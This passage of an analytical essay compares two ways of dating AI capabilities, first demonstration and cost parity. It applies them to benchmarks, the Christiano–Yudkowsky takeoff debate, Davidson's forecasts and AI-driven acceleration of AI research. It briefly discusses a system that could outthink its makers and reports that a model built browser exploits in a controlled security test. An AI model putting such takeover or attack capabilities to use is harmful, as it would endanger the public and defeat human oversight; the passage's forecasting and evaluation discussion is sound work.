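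The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces puzzles with simple games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. Scores rose from under 8% to almost 100% in eight weeks.

Some of the increase since July came from a change in the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two setups. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% when it kept its hidden reasoning between moves, as OpenAI's own tools allow. ARC Prize announced only with this result that it would report both setups from then on, so the fairest score to compare with July's is probably 62.7%, roughly double that of Opus 5.

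In the standard setup, Astra's best-scoring setting was also its cheapest, at about $26,000 for the whole set. The medium setting cost $48,000 and scored 38.6%, so extra spending did not cause the rise. A model that understands a game plays fewer moves, and each move costs money.

Astra was still far more expensive than a person. Its 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. People received $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is at most $17.78 a game, so Astra cost about 19 times as much. The first demonstration at this level dates from September 2026, and if the cost falls thirteenfold a year, parity would come a little over a year later. ARC Prize lists later scores without costs, so parity could come sooner or may already have come.

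ARC Prize adds that a person's brain uses only about 0.07 cents of electricity per game and calls this a closer comparison with AI than the fee. It is not a closer comparison for a buyer, because nobody can hire a person for the price of the electricity their brain uses. A parity date based on energy would mark when AI matched people in physical efficiency.

### When many tasks reach parity together

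Cost parity can also make progress look more abrupt than first demonstration does. Suppose AI has already done a thousand kinds of office work at some price, and its cost on all of them falls by the same factor *f* each year. The time between the first kind reaching parity and the last is

ln(highest cost ratio ÷ lowest cost ratio) ÷ ln(*f*) years

If AI now costs between 5 and 5,000 times as much as human labor across a thousand kinds of task, and its costs fall thirteenfold a year, the tasks reach cost parity over a span of 2.7 years. If the ratios run only from 5 to 10, no task reaches parity for more than seven months, and then all of them do within just over three months. This could happen even if the first demonstrations were spread over a decade and the price of AI stayed on trend.

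Progress dated by cost parity looks most abrupt after a sudden price cut. If the provider of a widely used model cuts its price to a tenth, every task on which the model cost between 1 and 10 times as much as a human reaches parity that day, even though the model has not improved. This assumes that most of the cost comes from the model rather than from checking its output.

Sharing fixed costs has a similar effect. In Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, automation was cost-effective for 23% of the relevant wages when each firm needed its own system, and for 88% if one system could serve the whole country. Launching such a service could therefore make automation worthwhile for most of the remaining work without any gain in accuracy. Firms would still take years to adopt it, so the effect on jobs would be less abrupt than the effect on costs.

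Another MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), directly tested the separate question of whether the underlying abilities are rising smoothly. It contrasts two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding on a small set of tasks and then moves on to the next set. In a rising tide, it gradually gets better at nearly everything.

One study collected over 17,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The evaluators were people who do those jobs. The study found substantial evidence of gradual improvement across many tasks and little evidence of sudden jumps. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, models produced minimally acceptable work about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. If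 the trend holds, success rates on most text-based tasks will average 80–95% by 2029. Near-perfect work would take several years longer.

METR's software results look much more like waves. On the simplest form of METR's fitted curve, with *b* equal to 1, the success rate on a task of fixed length rises from 50% to 65% when the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.86. That is a little less than one doubling, so it takes about three to six months at the doubling times METR and others have estimated, compared with fifteen months in the MIT data. The choice of date can't explain the difference, because neither success rate depends on cost. Differences between the tasks probably explain more of it. METR's are all technical, and most have a clear test of success, while the MIT tasks come from many occupations and people judged the results.

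A steady rise in success rates can take many tasks past cost parity at about the same time. If running a model costs almost nothing, AI reaches parity on a task when its success rate exceeds the cost of one check as a share of the human price. Suppose a check costs 60% of the human price. At a 50% success rate, using AI costs 1.2 times the human price, and at 65% it costs 0.92 times. Every task with a check that costs between 50% and 65% of the human price would therefore have reached parity during the fifteen months in which the average success rate rose from 50% to 65%, if its own success rate followed the average. The success rates alone would have shown no sudden change.

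### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about whether AI progress will be abrupt is between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself. The worse version might be more expensive, slower, less reliable or less general. If many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. Christiano concludes that before there is incredibly powerful AI, there will be very powerful AI that has already sped up economic growth a great deal.

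Christiano treats nuclear weapons as the best counterexample, but an unusual one, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. He doesn't think human evolution is a counterexample. Chimpanzees are bad at science and engineering, but natural selection had not favored those skills, so the gap between chimpanzees and people doesn't show that a small improvement suddenly made technology possible.

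Yudkowsky replied in an exchange with Christiano that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2021. He accepted that weaker systems would come first but doubted that they would change the world in proportion to their abilities. He takes human evolution as evidence that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects. He also expects regulation and slow-moving industries to keep weaker AI from adding much to world output, so a far stronger system could arrive without output first doubling in four years. He distrusts smooth curves chosen in hindsight, because a forecaster has to know in advance which curve matters and what an AI will be able to do at each point on it.

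Christiano's premise covers both dates, because an expensive first demonstration is one of his worse versions, worse in price. The o3 preview fits the pattern well, since it cost $4,560 to do what cost $0.67 within nineteen months. But his conclusion is about affordable systems, because he defines a slow takeoff by world output, and a system that costs a thousand times as much as a person adds almost nothing to that.

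Yudkowsky's argument from evolution concerns demonstrations, because it is about what a slightly better design can do and depends little on what that design costs to run. A single copy of a system that could outthink its makers would be dangerous even if it cost far more to run than their salaries. His argument about regulation concerns affordable systems, and it implies that cost parity may matter less than Christiano's account suggests. Even if AI could do much of the work in medicine or house-building for less than people charge, the rules might not allow it.

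Both men could therefore agree on every first demonstration and parity date and still disagree about how useful the second-best system will be, and how much of that usefulness will show up in the economy before the best one exists. The parity lag matters to Christiano's side mainly as the warning period that Ord describes. If the strong system is cheap from the first day, as most of METR's results suggest for software work, there is no such period, but the weaker, equally cheap systems that Christiano expects would still have come before it.

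Changing the date affects how much weight some of the evidence in the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano deserves. The size of the o3 jump supports Yudkowsky less if we exclude the gains that came from the largest budget. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is harder for Christiano to dismiss because higher spending doesn't explain it, though a score on a set of games is weak evidence of economic value.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave a probability of about 8%, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, probably with heavy spending on each problem. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence, since both thought it unlikely. If they had instead forecast when an AI could do this for no more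 than a medallist would charge, 2025 might have been too early for either of them to win.

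## Which date to use for which question

An employer, an army and an AI laboratory may need different dates for the same capability because they would pay different amounts for it. The date of first demonstration suits a buyer who will pay any price, and the date of cost parity suits one who will pay no more than a person would charge for the same work. Most buyers fall in between, so it helps to ask who would use the capability and how much it would be worth to them.

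### Jobs and output

Forecasts of employment, wages and economic output should use the date of cost parity, because an employer who wants to cut costs has no reason to replace a translator with an AI system that costs more. The best-known forecasts include cost parity in some form.

The main surveys of AI researchers use the milestone of high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply" than people. This is a demanding version of cost parity, because machines have to beat people rather than match them, and a single remaining task delays the date. If AI met this condition on 99 tasks out of 100 in 2030 and on the last in 2050, the date would be 2050.

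Survey answers vary too much to show what difference the cost condition makes. The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, *AI Futures Model*, cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For every occupation, the median was 2116, although an occupation is just a collection of tasks.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, counted shares of tasks in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, which avoids making the date depend on the last, hardest task. The report covers cognitive tasks, meaning work that people could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes a plumber's decision about which pipe to replace, but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. If proofreading earned people $10 billion out of $1 trillion in total pay, it would count for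 1%.

AI can "readily" perform a task, in Davidson's sense, if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and reorganisation the task needs, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. The profit condition is a form of cost parity that includes integration costs. The one-year condition excludes tasks that AI could do cheaply but only after more than a year of reorganisation.

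Davidson's main measure of takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. He defines these milestones by profit but leaves cost out of the calculation, because he expected AI to be cheaper than a person as soon as it could do a task at all. He estimated that ten chips, rented for a total of $10 an hour, could do about as much computing as a human brain, and prices were falling. If he is right, first demonstration and cost parity would fall on the same date.

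Davidson writes in a footnote that if the first system to do a valuable task is very expensive to run, it makes more sense to track when automation becomes profitable. Some systems since then have been that expensive. The most expensive run of OpenAI's o3 preview on the ARC-AGI puzzles cost about a thousand times what people were paid, while leading models do METR's software tasks for a few per cent of an engineer's wage. Davidson's shortcut therefore works for much of software engineering but not for every hard problem. If the last tasks AI learns to do are also the ones that are very expensive at first, his takeoff will last longer when measured by cost parity than by first demonstration.

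Summaries can easily leave out the profit condition. In a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained that "can automate" means "is theoretically smart enough to automate", which describes first demonstration. A reader who took the definition from Alexander and the evidence from company accounts would be comparing two different dates.

### Davidson's forecasts

The table gives Davidson's probabilities from 2023, which he warned were still changing. They assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks (his definition of AGI) arrives by 2100. The last column assumes that training such a system takes about a hundred-thousandth of the computing in his main estimate.

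| Length of takeoff | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI is much easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | | |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower in the AI research column because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding up its own development. Takeoff measured from 20% of AI research therefore starts earlier.

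These figures are now mainly of historical interest. With Davidson's original settings, his model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project notes that computing and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that updating the model with recent data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If AGI turns out to need much less computing than he assumed, the last column will have been the better forecast.

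Davidson also separates two kinds of takeoff. *Capabilities takeoff* is how fast AI's abilities improve around human level, and *impact takeoff* is how fast its effects on the world grow. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years. He thought putting AI to work, from 20% of tasks to over 95%, would take about ten years, provided the AI does what people want. He expected this to take longer because new technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers and organisations resist replacement, and people will be cautious about letting AI make important decisions.

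Cost parity measures capability rather than impact, since it is about what firms could profitably do. It marks when effects on jobs can begin, though they may take years longer. Davidson measures impact by growth in world output, for example by the time annual growth takes to go from 5% to 20%. He puts recent growth at about 3% and would not count a rebound from a war or disaster.

Automating all cognitive labour might raise output less than expected, because building a house still requires bricks and machines. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay the same. Someone forecasting output from parity dates therefore also needs to consider physical bottlenecks.

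### Dangerous capabilities

A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons shouldn't wait for cost parity. An attacker may need to succeed only once, and that success can be worth far more than a specialist's pay. Many attackers couldn't hire a specialist anyway, because few people have the skill and most of them would refuse. Davidson makes the related point that economic statistics may not show the effects of AI until long after it has developed dangerous capabilities.

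First demonstration is the better date here, but cost still matters because it limits who can use the capability. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a model had broken into its hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168. A month earlier, in *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart described a controlled test by Epoch AI in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. At prices like these, criminals as well as states can afford such attacks.

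When the first success is expensive, the formula for the parity lag still works if the attacker's budget, *B*, replaces the human wage. A capability that first costs *C* becomes affordable after ln(*C* ÷ *B*) ÷ ln(*f*) years. The budgets in the table are assumptions, as is the $1 million cost of the first success.

| Attacker's budget | Delay if costs fall 13× a year | Delay if costs fall 3× a year |
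|---|---|---|
| $1 million (a state) | None | None |
| $100,000 (a criminal group) | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |
| $1,000 (one person) | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |

The same reasoning applies to the budget for a safety test. An evaluator who stops each attempt at $1,000 may truthfully report that the model failed, even though an attacker with $1 million could have succeeded with it. Evaluators should keep spending until the results stop improving or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker would pay. They should also switch off safeguards that an attacker could remove, as anyone can try to do with an open-weight model.

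For some kinds of misuse, even the date of cost parity is too early. Suppose a fraudster earns an average of five cents for each personalised message, and a person would charge $2 to write one. An AI that writes them for $1 each is cheaper than the person, but the fraud still loses money. It becomes profitable when a message costs less than five cents, a fortieth of the human price.

### AI research

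AI companies will sometimes pay more for an agent than for a human because speed is worth so much to them. Suppose an engineer takes two weeks to run an experiment and costs $10,000, while an agent does it in a day for $20,000. The cost ratio is 2, so the agent has not reached parity. But it saves 13 days, so it is worth using if each day of delay would cost the company more than about $770. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $100 million a day, so delaying even a tiny part of that work costs more than $770 a day.

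The AI Futures Project's milestones reflect this kind of choice.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
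| Artificial superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An August 2026 update by the AI Futures Project defines the Automated Coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher. Both definitions depend on which workforce a company would keep, so cost and speed count along with skill. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guesses that an Automated Coder would make coding about 20 times as fast, while the group's full model gives about 32 times.

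Neither milestone requires cost parity. In an invented example, a company pays its engineers $500 million a year, and AI that codes 20 times as fast costs $15 billion. The AI costs 1.5 times as much as the engineers for the same amount of code. The company might still choose the AI, because no amount of hiring would make its engineers 20 times as fast. But if the AI cost $100 billion, the company would probably keep the engineers, even though the AI was just as capable.

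A reader of one of the AI Futures Project's posts found the firing test vague. For a company, losing all its engineers could be catastrophic or only a setback, and the company might already have dismissed them because their work was no longer worth the pay. The reader suggested watching for when spending on AI reaches some fraction of payroll. That is easier to observe, but it doesn't measure cost parity either, because a company that spends as much on AI as on engineers may be getting half as much work from the AI or twenty times as much.

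First demonstration matters for AI research mainly because it can start a feedback loop. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson argued that a company able to train an AI researcher would have enough chips to run a huge number of copies. In his example, the chips used for training could run the model 40 million times a second. Even if the first such system needed a thousand runs to match one second of human thought, the company would have the equivalent of 40,000 people thinking at once, compared with the hundreds who work on a laboratory's best models. He added that later models would need fewer runs to match human experts.

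AI researchers could also cut their own running costs. In another of Davidson's examples, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the results double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. The two copies achieve the next doubling in two months if it takes four papers, or in four months if it takes eight, so progress can speed up or slow down. Either way, the cost of the AI's work falls to a quarter of its original level, after five or seven months in total. An AI researcher that initially cost four times as much as a human would then reach cost parity without any new chips.

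Davidson thought the evidence on which path is more likely was close to the dividing line. An Epoch AI study of image-recognition programs found that each doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the one before, which would put AI just on the accelerating side. He considered the need for large experiments the strongest objection. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up most of the cost, so cheaper AI researchers would have reduced it only slightly.

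There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4% that a speed-up that large would happen by November 2026. In 2023 Davidson guessed that AI would speed up AI research by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8 by the time it could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. Either AI is closer to automating 20% of those tasks than it appears, or AI research is further ahead of the rest of the economy than he expected.

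Lifland and colleagues think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. If they are right, a government that waited until AI did every research task for less than a researcher's salary would learn about the speed-up after much of it had happened.

### Work that no person can do

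The date of cost parity adds nothing to the date of first demonstration when no human could do the work at any price. A mathematician can't quote a fee for proving a statement that nobody has managed to prove. If the human price is infinite, any AI proof has a cost ratio of zero, whether it cost $100 or $100 million, so parity falls on the day of the first demonstration.

An analyst could estimate what people would eventually have spent on the proof. Suppose five mathematicians, each paid $200,000 a year, would have found it in ten years. They would have cost $10 million, so if the AI proof cost $1 million, the ratio of AI cost to human cost is 0.1. If they would have needed only one year, the ratio is 1. Nobody knows how long the mathematicians would have taken, so the ratio is mostly a guess.

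The result's value to a buyer is a better benchmark. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. A system expected to solve one of them for less than $1 million is worth running for the prize alone. The date when such a system first exists is useful to an investor, but it should have its own name because it isn't the date of cost parity.

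Falling costs are also hard to track for discoveries. Once a proof is public, later models may learn it in training, so reproducing it for a dollar doesn't show that a cheaper model could have found it. A sounder method is to give each new system a fresh set of unsolved problems of similar difficulty and record the cost per problem solved. But difficulty is hard to judge reliably in advance, and the problems that remain unsolved tend to be the harder ones.

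Cost parity is also hard to apply to artificial superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project defines it, because the best human expert would do a worse job on nearly every task. A buyer could still compare prices for work at the expert's level, but AI may have reached parity there long before superintelligence.

### When there are too few chips

A task can reach cost parity for one buyer even if there aren't enough chips to do it for everyone. One law firm can have its contracts translated cheaply today, but that doesn't mean AI could take over all the world's translation. Davidson accounts for this by saying that AI "could automate" a task only if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI would have to be able to write more than a billion emails of similar quality a day.

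Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents the available chips could run at once. They start with projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They then calculate how many chips that memory would supply and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI, which published the full study, gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents using leading models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the central estimate is about 1.9 billion.

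An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. The agents running leading models could therefore work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye estimate that the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

An hour of an agent's time may produce less finished work than an hour of a person's. If it replaces only half an hour once failures are counted, replacing all American knowledge workers would take about 48 million agents, which is more than the low estimate but well under the high one. Companies also need chips for training and research. If only a fifth of the computing were available for paid work, as Li and Bye assume when they estimate revenue, there would be 7 to 34 million agents, too few even at the high end.

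The shortage disappears if agents are much faster than people. In the occupational study described earlier, agents took 88% less time than people on tasks that both completed. If that were true of all knowledge work, the number of agents needed would fall from 48 million to about 6 million, and even the low estimate of supply would be enough. The calculation depends more on how fast agents do ordinary work than on the exact number of chips.

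A shortage can also undo cost parity, so the date of parity marks only when AI first became cheap enough. Davidson warned that heavy demand might push chip prices back up. If the translation agency pays $300 per acceptable contract using AI, against $400 for a human translator, a rise of more than a third in the AI cost wipes out the saving. Providers would sell scarce computing to whoever paid most, so AI might do expensive legal work while translators kept their jobs, even if both tasks had reached parity at the old price.

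Shortages may not last long. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the 4.6-fold annual growth continued, a sevenfold shortage would last about fifteen months.

There could instead be a glut of computing. Li and Bye calculate that selling a fifth of the computing at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue continued its recent fivefold annual growth, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If demand falls that far short, providers will probably have to cut prices, and more tasks will reach cost parity sooner.

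### Reporting both dates

Giving both dates usually takes one extra sentence. A report on the invented translation system might read: "AI first translated the contract to the lawyers' standard in March of year 1, for 12.5 times a translator's fee. It reached cost parity in September of year 2." The checklist covers what a reader needs in order to check those dates or use them for another purpose.

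1. Say who would use the capability and roughly what it is worth to them.
2. State the task, skill bar, success rate, test conditions and human comparison.
3. Give the date of the first demonstration, the date the evidence became public, and the last known failure before it.
4. Report the amount spent, the number of attempts, and whether results were still improving when spending stopped.
5. Give the cost per success, including failed attempts and checking, and the human price used for comparison.
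6. Give the date of cost parity at both a low and a high wage, and say how many tasks the buyer needs done.
7. If AI has not reached parity, give the current cost ratio and the assumed rate at which costs will fall.
8. If no person could do the work, give the cost alone and leave the parity date blank.
9. Say whether there is enough computing to do the task for everyone who would want it.
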